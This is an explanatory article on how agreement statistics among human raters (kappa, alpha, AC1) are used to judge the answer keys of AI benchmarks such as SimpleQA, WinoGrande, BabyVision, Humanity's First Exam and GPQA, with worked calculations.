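# Agreement among human raters as a test of AI benchmark answer keys

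## How answer keys are made and how agreement is measured

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called *items*, on which researchers score AI models. Each item has an *answer key*, the answer or set of answers that the benchmark counts as correct. A model's score is usually the share of items on which its output matches the key. When a key is wrong, a model loses a point for a right answer and gains one for making the same mistake as the key. Once the best models miss only a few percent of the items, wrong keys on a few percent of the items are enough to make comparisons between those models unreliable.

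Some answer keys need almost no human judgement, because a proof checker can verify a proof and a computer can add two numbers. For most of what benchmarks cover, someone has to decide what a sentence implies, what a recording contains or which of four options fits best. These people are called *raters* (many papers call them annotators, older ones coders). *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 2,204 multiple-choice questions about recorded Korean speech, with keys made in several ways. For questions about a speaker's age or gender, the key comes from records that accompany the recordings. For questions about how often a word occurs, a program counts it in the transcript. A language model wrote the questions about facts and topics, and human raters reviewed them. For questions about a speaker's job or role, a rater listened to the clip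 and wrote both question and key by hand.

Where human raters took part, one rater wrote or prepared the item, and another answered it from the audio alone. The builders kept the item only if the second rater picked the intended answer and no other option was defensible. Answering without seeing the key is called *blind answering*. It is more demanding than the common alternative of showing raters an answer and asking whether they approve of it.

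### Two uses of one rate

Builders use an *acceptance threshold*, a minimum rate of agreement among raters, to decide whether to keep an item or release a dataset. Under the Korean rule, which applies to single items, builders keep an item only if two people give the same answer. A builder can also set a threshold for a whole dataset by having new raters answer a sample of it and publishing the share of answers that match.

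An *agreement ceiling* is the claim that no model can meaningfully score higher than the rate at which humans agree. On this view, if two careful people give the same answer on 94 percent of the items, a model that scores 97 percent has merely learned the habits of whoever wrote the key. SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, comes with an agreement figure that readers may or may not interpret as such a ceiling.

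These uses rest on different assumptions about disagreement. A builder who treats 94 percent agreement as a pass mark assumes that the other 6 percent reflects remaining errors, few enough to accept. If 94 percent is a ceiling, that disagreement is part of the task, and no amount of checking would remove it. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what the rate measures, which depends on the statistic and on how the answers are distributed across the categories.

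### Percent agreement and luck

*Percent agreement* is the number of items on which two raters give the same answer, divided by the number of items. With three or more raters, the usual method is to compare every pair. If two of three raters choose A and one chooses B, one of the three pairs agrees, so the item scores 0.33. The dataset's score is the average over all items.

Raters sometimes agree by chance. Carletta (1996) gives the basic arithmetic in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, the article that made the kappa statistic standard in computational linguistics. Two raters who pick at random between two equally common categories agree half the time, and with four categories they agree a quarter of the time. If both raters label items at random but use the same one of two categories 95 percent of the time, they will agree on 90.5 percent of the items by chance (0.95 × 0.95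 + 0.05 × 0.05). An observed agreement of 90 percent is then slightly worse than chance, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement statistics.

Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what raters would reach by guessing with their usual answer frequencies. Nearly all the statistics for it share one formula:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

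The numerator is the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

How much this correction lowers the agreement figure depends on the kind of benchmark item. If two raters type free answers to factual questions, they will almost never match by luck, so expected agreement is close to zero and an observed agreement of 94 percent gives a kappa near 0.94. If they choose among four options and use all four equally often, expected agreement is 0.25 and the same 94 percent gives a kappa of 0.92. If they only approve or reject items, and each approves 95 percent of them, expected agreement is 0.905 and kappa drops to 0.37.

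### One table, five statistics

Artstein and Poesio use a small example that is easy to redo by hand. Two raters sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information:

| | Rater A: statement | Rater A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.70. *Cohen's kappa*, which applies to exactly two raters, estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Rater A chooses "statement" 30 percent of the time and rater B 40 percent, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the utterances. Both would choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of them. Expected agreement is therefore 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about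 0.35, which means that observed agreement is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item. It ignores who said what and pools all the answers, here 35 percent statements and 65 percent requests, which gives an expected agreement of 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545. (Despite its name it generalises an older statistic, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's. Artstein and Poesio blame this unfortunate choice of name for much of the confusion in the later literature.)

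*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). It can be calculated with missing answers, and it lets a researcher count some disagreements as worse than others, which is useful for numbers or points on a scale. When all disagreements count the same, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small-sample correction.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same general formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of one category. In the dialogue example, this is 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455. With K categories, expected agreement is the sum of p(1 − p) over all categories, divided by K − 1.

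| Statistic | Source of the chance estimate | Expected agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | none | – | 0.700 |
| Cohen's kappa | each rater's own totals | 0.540 | 0.348 |
| Fleiss' kappa | pooled totals | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | pooled totals, small-sample correction | 0.543 | 0.344 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2p(1 − p) from pooled totals | 0.455 | 0.450 |

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha are within 0.01 of each other in the table, and they are usually this close in practice. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, calls alpha mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with no missing answers. The table shows that this is slightly wrong. The algebra in Artstein and Poesio shows that alpha is instead close to Scott's pi, and that the two converge only as the amount of data grows.

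AC1 differs from the other statistics because its chance term falls towards 0 as one category comes to dominate, while the chance term in Fleiss' kappa rises towards 1. With two categories, the two terms always add up to exactly 1, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) set out in *Multi-Label Agreement*. They stress that "chance" is a model of what raters would do if they were not really judging the items, not something observed in the data. Each statistic has its own model.

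### When nearly every item falls into one category

The method of estimating chance agreement strongly affects the agreement score when raters check finished benchmark items, because most finished items are fine. Kim and colleagues drew 360 released items from their Korean benchmarks and gave each to two of four bilingual raters, none of whom had helped build the dataset. Each rater judged independently whether the item contained enough evidence to determine the intended answer unambiguously. On the 353 items that received both judgements, raw agreement was 92.1 percent, Cohen's kappa was 0.147 and AC1 was 0.913.

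The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts. Both raters approved 322 items, both rejected 3, and they disagreed on 28. If one rater approved 23 of those 28 and the other approved the remaining 5, the formulas give both published coefficients. The raters' approval rates are then about 98 and 93 percent, and two people who approved items at those rates without looking at them would agree 90.7 percent of the time. The observed agreement of 92.1 percent is only 1.4 points higher, which is why kappa is so low.

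Kim and colleagues report AC1 as their main coefficient and call the low kappa a known artefact of lopsided data. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) presented AC1 as a more stable coefficient for these "paradoxes of kappa". *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) even suggests that researchers might always use it. In its example, which is close to the Korean one, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the trial randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84 percent, kappa was 0.042 and AC1 was 0.881.

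Artstein and Poesio take the opposite view, that the low kappa is surprising but justified. Reliability means that raters can tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common, raters who cannot tell them apart will still agree on most items. The test is therefore whether raters agree on the rare category. Artstein and Poesio show that for lopsided data with two categories, kappa is close to the proportion of one rater's rare-category items that the other rater also puts in that category.

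For answer keys this seems the stronger argument, since an audit is meant to find bad items, and those are rare. In the Korean check, at least one rater rejected 31 items, and both rejected only 3 of those. AC1 does little to prevent overinterpretation of such data. If two raters had approved items at random, each at the pooled rate of 95 percent, AC1 would still have been about 0.90. Menzner and Leidner note more generally that AC1 can be positive even when raters draw their answers independently from the same skewed distribution.

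The low kappa for the Korean items weakens confidence that another pair of raters would reject the same items, or that an item both raters approved has no fault. It does not show that the items are bad. The headline estimate of 91.2 percent answerable items counts an item as valid only if both raters approved it, so every disagreement already lowers that estimate. The kappa of 0.147 is also uncertain because it depends on so few rejections. If both raters had rejected two of the items they split on, kappa would have been about 0.25. In the study of clinical trials, the 95 percent confidence interval around the kappa of 0.042 ran from −1 to 1, the whole range of possible values.

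A comparison across languages shows that Fleiss' kappa can be low because the data are lopsided, even when raters usually agree. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, had three professional raters per language decide whether exam and quiz questions required culture-specific knowledge, with 100 questions in each of five languages. All three raters agreed on 84 percent of the questions in Danish and 91 percent in Estonian. AC1 was also similar, at 0.88 and 0.91, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 for Danish and 0.83 for Estonian. By majority vote, 97 of the 100 Danish questions fell in one category, while the Estonian questions split 22 to 78. The Estonian raters showed that they could draw the distinction, but the Danish raters had so few chances to do so that their result is weak evidence of their skill or lack of it.

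A high AC1 can also hide a real weakness. Zec and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.78 but a kappa of only 0.23 for another feature of the same clinical trials, their design. They add that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the standard one. In the extreme case, when one rater gives the same answer every time, expected agreement equals observed agreement and Cohen's kappa is 0, however often the other rater agrees. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, records a kappa of 0.000 for this reason.

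Menzner and Leidner recommend that researchers choose their main statistic before seeing the results and publish it with the raw agreement, the share of each category and at least one alternative coefficient. When two raters choose between two labels, it would be even better to publish the counts for all four combinations of their answers, since a reader can compute every statistic from them.

### Where the customary cut-offs come from

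Having computed a coefficient, a builder still has to decide whether it is high enough. Two scales dominate, and neither has much behind it.

A well-known set of labels for kappa values comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They analysed how two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, classified 218 patients for multiple sclerosis on a four-point scale. To keep their wording consistent, they labelled ranges of kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example, but researchers have since applied the labels to many other kinds of data.

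The other scale comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and media. Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook treated values above 0.80 as good and values between 0.667 and 0.80 as fit for tentative conclusions only. Carletta introduced these figures to computational linguists along with Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the coding will be used, but the figures spread more widely than the caveat. By 2004, Krippendorff was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio reviewed a decade of practice and concluded that deciding what counts as adequate agreement was still "little more than a black art".

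Both scales were made for kappa or alpha. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review of rater statistics in medical imaging, warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the Landis and Koch labels do not carry over to AC1. If the labels are applied to both anyway, the same 353 pairs of judgements in the Korean audit rate as "slight" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Percent agreement has no accepted scale, and the 94 percent example showed that no single scale could hold across different kinds of question.

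A sensible cut-off for agreement would depend on what the benchmark is used for. A benchmark that has to separate two models one point apart needs keys with fewer errors than one that tells a weak model from a strong one, so a general table that describes levels of agreement with adjectives cannot supply the cut-off.

### Agreement and truth

All of these statistics measure *reliability*, which is whether raters repeat each other's answers. They don't measure *validity*, which for an answer key means that the key is right. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, hold that conclusions from human-coded data deserve trust only after researchers have demonstrated reliability. Reliability is therefore necessary, but it doesn't establish validity. If an item has a single correct answer and two raters disagree, at least one of them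 is wrong, but if they agree, both may still be wrong. When an item is ambiguous, so that competent people can defend more than one answer, disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that either rater is wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to witnesses, who may share a prejudice and be objectively wrong together.

Raters can agree on a wrong answer for ordinary reasons. Before translating English benchmarks into Korean, Kim and colleagues screened the English answer keys and found that some still gave a country's former capital and others accepted only one language for a multilingual country. Two careful raters using the same outdated reference book would agree on the old capital every time. James adds that oversimplified or biased instructions can produce high agreement by themselves, because every rater applies the same bad rule.

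How the raters worked matters as much as the agreement figure they reached. Krippendorff's conditions for a reliability study, as Artstein and Poesio report them, include written instructions fixed in advance and raters who work independently. Raters who discuss an item and settle on an answer have carried out *adjudication*. This may well improve the key, but agreement has to be measured from the answers they gave before the discussion. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two raters judged separately, and the researchers recorded their agreement before the raters resolved their differences. Raters who are long-standing colleagues of the benchmark's builder may agree because they know the project's aims. In that case, their agreement is weak evidence that strangers with the same instructions would reach the same answers.

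Agreement among raters can be evidence of truth, and it is stronger evidence when the raters have different biases. Artstein and Poesio imagine an investor who consults two analysts, a habitual optimist and a habitual pessimist. They will agree less often than two like-minded analysts would, but when both say "buy", the investor has better reason to believe them.

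## What benchmark builders do and what their figures near 94 percent mean

Three benchmarks report human scores of about 94 percent: SimpleQA (94.4), BabyVision (94.1) and WinoGrande (94.0). The similarity is a coincidence, because the figures measure different things. SimpleQA's figure is how often a third person gave the answer that two others had already agreed on. WinoGrande's figure is the accuracy of a three-person majority vote, and BabyVision's is the average test score of 16 adults. Only SimpleQA's figure approximates a rate of agreement between people.

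### SimpleQA: a third answer to 1,000 questions

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write the questions, and Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*.

A trainer wrote a question and its answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The question had to have one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Trainers could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, for instance, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. They had to ask for the city or the company. The trainer then marked the answers of four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one model had got it wrong. Classifiers built on ChatGPT flagged questions with remaining problems,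 such as missing units, and trainers revised them.

A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first answer, and also judged whether the question had a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same. Wei and colleagues deleted the question if the two answers differed or if the second trainer objected on either point. They also required the two to four sources that trainers gave for each question to come from at least two different websites.

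These steps left only questions on which the two trainers agreed, so their agreement could no longer be used to measure quality. To measure it, the researchers gave a third trainer 1,000 finished questions chosen at random. A ChatGPT grader counted 944 of the answers as correct. The researchers then read the other 56 themselves.

| Reason for the mismatch | Questions |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
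| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or key had a real fault | 28 |

Fifteen of the 56 mismatches were grading errors, so the third trainer actually matched the key on 95.9 percent of the questions. In all, the grader or the trainer caused 28 of the mismatches, and real faults in the items caused the other 28, which is the basis for the estimate that about 3 percent of the items are bad. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), presents this as the dataset's "inherent error rate". With 28 faults in a sample of 1,000, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 1.9 to 4.0 percent, or about 84 to 174 questions in the full set.

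In most of these faults, the key seems to be defensible, but so does another answer. The most common kinds that Wei and colleagues list are questions that allow more than one reading, reputable sources that contradict each other, and questions with several correct answers. One question asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. Another asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and two websites give different dates. A third trainer exposes this kind of ambiguity only by happening to read the question differently or open a different website from the first two. Otherwise, the question counts as a match. A fourth trainer would probably have found more ambiguous questions among the 944.

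The estimate also leaves out every error that all three trainers shared. The researchers warn that their grader may have accepted some answers that did not match, but they looked for faults only among the 56 mismatches. If all three trainers copied the same wrong date, the question counts as one of the 944 matches. That could easily happen, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. The rule about two websites gives some protection, but websites copy from Wikipedia, and only one of the two trainers had to find the second website. If 1 percent of the 944 matches contained a shared error, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the share of faulty questions would be 3.7 percent instead of 2.8. Apart from sampling error, 3 percent is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a best guess. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) has since introduced a set of 1,000 prompts that other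 researchers filtered and modified from the original dataset.

### WinoGrande: a majority vote of three

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a part of a sentence refers to. In one item, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the reader has to decide which of them has less time to get ready for school. Every item has two options.

For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, write about 77,000 such questions. Three other workers checked each question. It passed if most of the three chose the intended option, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and the words next to the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 questions, or 68 percent, passed. The researchers do not report how many questions failed for each reason, so the number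 of wrong keys among the rejected questions is unknown. If all three workers guess between the two options, their majority will still match the key half the time. As a test of the key alone, the majority vote is much weaker than SimpleQA's requirement that two people produce the same free-text answer.

The researchers next removed questions that simple classifiers could solve from statistical patterns. That left 12,282 questions, of which 1,767 form the test set and 1,267 the development set. For the human score, they compared the majority vote of three crowd workers on each question with the key. The two matched on 94.0 percent of the test set and 94.1 percent of the development set.

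A majority vote of three workers corrects many individual mistakes, so 94 percent overstates how well a single worker did, probably by several points. If each worker were right 85 percent of the time and erred independently of the others, the majority would be right on 94 percent of the questions. Real workers tend to get the same sentences wrong, which makes voting less effective, so the individual rate was probably above 85 percent. Sakaguchi and colleagues don't report that rate. They describe the result as laymen solving the problems "with 94% accuracy", and later researchers have repeated it in that form. *WinoWhat* (2025), a study based on paraphrases of WinoGrande sentences, gives the figure simply as human accuracy.

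The vote went against the key on about 106 of the 1,767 test questions. During validation, a majority of a different panel of three crowd workers had matched the key on every one of those questions. Some of the 106 keys may be wrong, some of the sentences may be ambiguous, and some of the workers may have been careless (a validator earned three cents per sentence). OpenAI's researchers read and sorted their 56 mismatches, but Sakaguchi and colleagues report nothing similar, so it is impossible to tell how much of the missing 6 percent is due to each cause.

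The unexplained 6 percent hardly mattered in 2019, when the best model scored 79.1 percent and trailed the human vote by 15 points. GPT-4 later reached 87.5 percent, according to the scores collected in *WinoWhat*, which left a gap about as large as that 6 percent. Outsiders can't recheck the test keys because the labels are not public, so many studies report results on the development set instead.

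A human score also depends on who takes the test and how. Sakaguchi and colleagues gave crowd workers the Winograd Schema Challenge as well, the 273 expert-written problems on which they had modelled WinoGrande. The workers scored 96.5 percent, while an earlier study had recorded a human score of 92.1 percent on the same challenge. Since two studies of one test can differ by 4.4 points, a single human score of 94 percent is at best a rough guide to what people can do.

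### BabyVision: sixteen adults take the test

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests models on visual tasks that young children can do, such as following one line through a tangle or spotting the shape that differs from the rest. The researchers began with about 4,000 candidate images. For each usable image, an annotator wrote a question, an answer and a step-by-step solution. Two experts then reviewed the item independently, and it entered the benchmark only if both accepted the answer and the reasoning. If they disagreed, the item went back to the annotator for revision, and the researchers discarded it if the dispute continued. This left 388 questions. In describing the review, the researchers do not report how often the two experts disagreed.

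The 94.1 percent comes from a later step, in which sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the entire benchmark and the researchers scored them against the finished key. The figure is therefore a human baseline. Chen and colleagues use it to show that the best model they tested, at 49.7 percent, was 44.4 points behind people, a conclusion that a few wrong answers in the key would not change.

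The baseline is much less useful for judging the key itself. A score of 94.1 percent means that the average adult missed about 23 questions. If all 16 adults missed the same 23 and gave the same alternative answers, any two of them would agree on 100 percent of the benchmark, and the keys to those 23 questions would be highly suspect. But the adults could also have missed 23 questions each with no overlap. On nearly every question, 15 adults would then confirm the key and one would miss it, and any two adults would agree on only 88 percent of the benchmark. The average score is the same in both cases, but the keys would be much more reliable in the second, where the adults agree less.

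Chen and colleagues publish the adults' scores by type of question. Adults averaged 100 percent on nine of the 22 types and did worst on unfolding cubes, with 77.8 percent. Their errors therefore cluster in certain types, which could be because people find those types hard or because those types have more bad keys. The number of adults who missed each question would be far more informative.

The same paper contains an actual agreement rate, 96.1 percent, which is easy to confuse with the human baseline. It comes from a companion benchmark in which models answer by drawing on the picture. An automatic judge and human graders gave the same verdict on 269 of 280 drawings by one model. This is evidence about the grading and doesn't show whether the answer keys are right.

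### Humanity's First Exam: from 321 seeds to 136 families

Google DeepMind's benchmark of elementary tasks has the most detailed record of human checking among these examples. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wanted tasks that people find easy and that strong models still sometimes fail, such as listing the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. They organised the benchmark in families, each with one original question, the *seed*, and several variants that change details such as names or layout but not the task.

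| Step | Requirement | Families left |
|---|---|---|
| Writing seeds | easy to explain, needs no expertise, at least one model fails | 321 |
| Writing variants | four variants per seed, each failed by at least one model | 315 |
| Human answers | at least three of four raters solve the seed | 251 |
| Audit | no serious ambiguity, wrong key, grading problem or variant that changes the task | 136 |
| Trimming | one variant dropped from each family | 136 |

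Four people solved each of the 315 seeds independently. They could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator, web search, copy-paste or language model. None of them had written or reviewed the task they were solving. Kelly and colleagues give no further information about the raters, such as their education, their total number or how they were recruited. The raters may have been ordinary adults or Google engineers, so it is hard to know whose abilities the figures describe.

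Another person then compared the answers with the key. Raters were right 80.3 percent of the time on all 315 seeds and 90.8 percent of the time on the 136 seeds in the final benchmark. The increase follows from the selection rule. If a seed survives only when at least three of four people solve it, accuracy on the surviving seeds cannot fall below 75 percent, whoever the raters are. All four raters solved 86 of the final seeds and three of four solved the other 50, which makes 494 right answers out of 544. (The benchmark also happens to contain 544 prompts, but these are 136 seeds with three variants each, and no rater solved the variants.)

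Kelly and colleagues at one point call these results "human agreement", but they count how many raters matched the key. Agreement between the raters, which can be calculated from the same counts, is lower. When agreement is measured over pairs of raters, a seed that three of the four solved scores 0.5. Average agreement on the final seeds is therefore (86 × 1 + 50 × 0.5) / 136, or 81.6 percent, compared with 90.8 percent when the same answers are checked against the key.

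The published counts also show that the raters' accuracy did not predict which families the auditors would later reject. Of the 251 seeds that passed the three-of-four rule, all four raters had solved 159 and three had solved 92, for an accuracy of 90.8 percent. The auditors then removed 115 of the 251 families, or 46 percent. The raters' accuracy was 90.8 percent on the seeds of the families that remained and 90.9 percent on those of the rejected families, where all four raters had solved 73 of the 115 seeds.

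The 115 removed families did not necessarily have wrong keys. The auditors removed a family if its seed or at least two of its variants had a problem, such as an unclear picture, difficulty with the automatic grader or a variant that had changed the task. Kelly and colleagues don't break the total down, and many of the faults may have been in variants that no rater had tried. Still, if they had stopped after the human check, they would have released 251 families, nearly half of which their own auditors removed.

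The three-of-four rule seems to have worked mainly as a test of difficulty, and the researchers call it "human simplicity." It eliminated 64 seeds, on which raters had given 156 wrong answers out of 256. Across all 315 seeds, the reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong answers to the rater and only four to the question or the key. On one seed, three of the four raters named a real treaty when the question was about an event that never happened. On another, three of the four left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence. If the reviewer was right, the majority was wrong on both seeds, and the rule eliminated questions whose keys were correct.

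Only the audit checked the answer keys for the variants, which make up 408 of the 544 prompts. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that models fail seeds and variants at similar rates. This is decent evidence that the variants are not much worse on average, but it doesn't show that any particular one is sound. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced only 11 failures. That variant had passed the audit, and it may simply be harder than the other prompts. The obvious way to find out would be to have four people answer it blind. The median time for solving a seed was between one and one and a half minutes, so getting four blind answers to every variant would take about 30 to 40 hours of work, which is not much for a benchmark from a large laboratory.

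### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

Benchmark builders often select questions that models fail, which makes the human check more important. Sound questions pass this filter only if they are hard for the model, but questions with wrong keys pass easily because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong keys, and that models fail one in five of the sound ones. A filter that keeps only the questions that models fail would keep 194 sound questions and all 30 bad ones. The filter alone would raise the share of wrong keys from 3 percent to 13 percent. These numbers are invented, but the share would rise with other numbers too, as long as models usually give the right answer.

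SimpleQA and *Humanity's Last Exam* both used filters of this kind before collecting the human answers, so the raters had a chance to catch bad items that the filter had concentrated. WinoGrande reversed the order. Crowd workers validated 53,000 questions, and the researchers then removed those that classifiers could predict too reliably. A question with the wrong label tends to survive this step, because a classifier that has learned the usual pattern will predict the other option. The share of bad keys could therefore be higher among the final 12,282 questions than among those the workers approved. The later majority-vote figure of 94.0 percent is compatible with this, but also with filtering that merely left the harder sentences.

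### When only specialists can answer

An ordinary adult with a web browser or a pencil can produce answers worth comparing with the keys of the benchmarks above, but not with the key of GPQA, a 2023 collection of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts wrote the GPQA questions, and two other experts in the same field then tried to answer each one.

On the full set, before any filtering, these validators matched the key 65 percent of the time. GPQA therefore estimates that up to about a third of the full set's questions contain mistakes. This is an upper limit because specialists in the same subfield know different things, and a validator may answer a sound question wrongly. The builders read all the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the cases where a validator had disagreed with the key, the validator then described a mistake of their own. Counting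 those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74 percent (65 plus a quarter of 35).

Most researchers use a subset of GPQA called Diamond. It contains only questions that both validators answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. Agreement on this subset is therefore close to 100 percent by design, much as it was for SimpleQA after the second trainer. The author puts the true share of sound questions between 74 and 100 percent and guesses that it is near the top of that range, but nobody has measured how often a validator reaches the keyed answer for a wrong reason.

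A physics question in GPQA shows how a faulty item can get through expert review. The first validator had chosen a different option but accepted the key, admitted a careless mistake and praised the question. The second pointed out that the question used a technical term for the wrong kind of object. By then the single round of revision was over, so the wording stayed. One of the formulas was also wrong. A physicist could still identify the intended option by ruling out the others, so the experts' answers supported the key despite the two errors.

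More validators would help, but specialists are expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000. Its experts earned close to $100 an hour, and each question took roughly two hours of paid time in all. Adults scored 29 points higher against BabyVision's key than experts did against GPQA's, but much of that gap comes from GPQA's questions being harder, so it doesn't show that BabyVision's key is better.

### Answering blind and approving an answer

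In SimpleQA, WinoGrande, GPQA and the seeds of *Humanity's First Exam*, the raters answered before they saw the key. Chen and colleagues call BabyVision's review double-blind, but they describe its two experts as verifying an answer that came with a written solution, so the experts seem not to have answered first. An expert can approve such an answer just by finding no fault in the solution. A persuasive solution based on a misreading of the picture might convince both experts, whereas two people working from the picture alone would have to make the same mistake separately. The variants in *Humanity's First Exam* have a similar weakness, since people audited them but did not have to solve them.

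Blind answering is not always the better check. A blind rater who reads an ambiguous question in the intended way will match the key, and the ambiguity stays hidden. An auditor looking for ambiguity can notice the other reading even if the intended one came to mind first. This may partly explain why the DeepMind audit removed 115 families after the reviewer had traced only four wrong answers to the question or key. SimpleQA's second trainer answered the question first and then judged whether it allowed only one answer. When questions take a minute or two, benchmark builders have little excuse for omitting either step.

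Even when raters answer without seeing the key, someone who has seen it usually reviews their answers. When a rater's answer differs from the key, the reviewer has to decide whether the rater or the question was at fault, and benchmark builders differ greatly in how they decide this.

| Benchmark | Answers that differed from the key | Share attributed to the rater | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
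| SimpleQA | 41 of 1,000, after correcting the grader | 32% | the builders read each answer and its source |
| GPQA, full set | about 35% | about 25% | the validator described their own mistake |
| *Humanity's First Exam*, 315 seeds | 248 of 1,260 | 98% | a reviewer compared each answer with the key |

Some of this variation reflects real differences between the questions. People who count letters without tools make many slips, and a reviewer can verify the correct count in seconds. A disputed question in quantum physics may be impossible to settle that quickly. But the burden of proof also differs. GPQA's builders cleared a question of fault only if the validator had described making a mistake, and they left all other cases open. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a single reviewer decided and almost always sided with the key. For example, all 50 wrong answers on the final seeds count as human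 error.

The standard for deciding whether a rater or a question is at fault can change an error estimate more than the raters' answers do. If OpenAI's researchers had blamed the third trainer as often as the DeepMind reviewer blamed the raters, they would have found about one faulty question among the 41 remaining mismatches instead of 28. SimpleQA's estimated error rate would then have been 0.1 percent, while agreement would have stayed at 94.4 percent.

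## What an agreement rate implies about correct answers

To judge an answer key, a benchmark builder needs to know how often each rater gives the correct answer. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) calls this rate *oracle accuracy*, after an all-knowing judge. Nobody can observe it directly. A researcher can calculate it from agreement only by making an assumption about how one rater's mistakes relate to another's, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

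### Two raters with independent errors

Suppose that every item has two options, one of them correct, and that two raters each pick the correct one with probability a. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake on an item makes the other's no more likely. The raters agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)²:

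agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 0.94 gives a² − a + 0.03 = 0, which has two solutions, so each rater is right on either about 96.9 percent of the items or about 3.1 percent. The answers alone cannot show which, because two people who are nearly always wrong agree as often as two who are nearly always right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that, in general, a researcher has to settle the direction by assumption, for example that a particular rater does better than chance. That assumption is safe for most benchmarks but less safe for trick questions, which people write because most readers get them wrong.

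If the higher solution is correct, both raters are wrong on only 0.1 percent of the items, so about one in a thousand of their shared answers is wrong. In that case, 94 percent agreement would be excellent evidence that an answer key is correct.

The number of options hardly changes the estimate. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly over the three wrong options, 94 percent agreement again implies an accuracy of 96.9 percent. With free answers, where two wrong answers almost never match, it implies 97.0 percent. In both cases the low solution disappears, because people who are usually wrong in scattered ways would rarely agree. Unequal raters don't change the average much either. One perfect rater and one who is right 94 percent of the time also agree on 94 percent of the items, and their average accuracy is 97 percent, but their answers don't show which one is perfect.

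### Mistakes that raters share

The assumption of independence does nearly all the work in this calculation. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give a formula for two-option items that holds without it:

agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two raters' error rates, and e₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong. If the raters agree on 94 percent of items, the formula gives an average accuracy of 97 percent minus e₁₂. The raters differ on the other 6 percent, and one of them must be wrong on each of those items, which lowers their average accuracy by 3 points. The agreement rate does not determine e₁₂, which can be anything from 0 to 94 percent.

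| Both raters wrong on | Average accuracy | Wrong answers among those they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of items (independent errors) | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| 3% | 94% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 87% | 10.6% |
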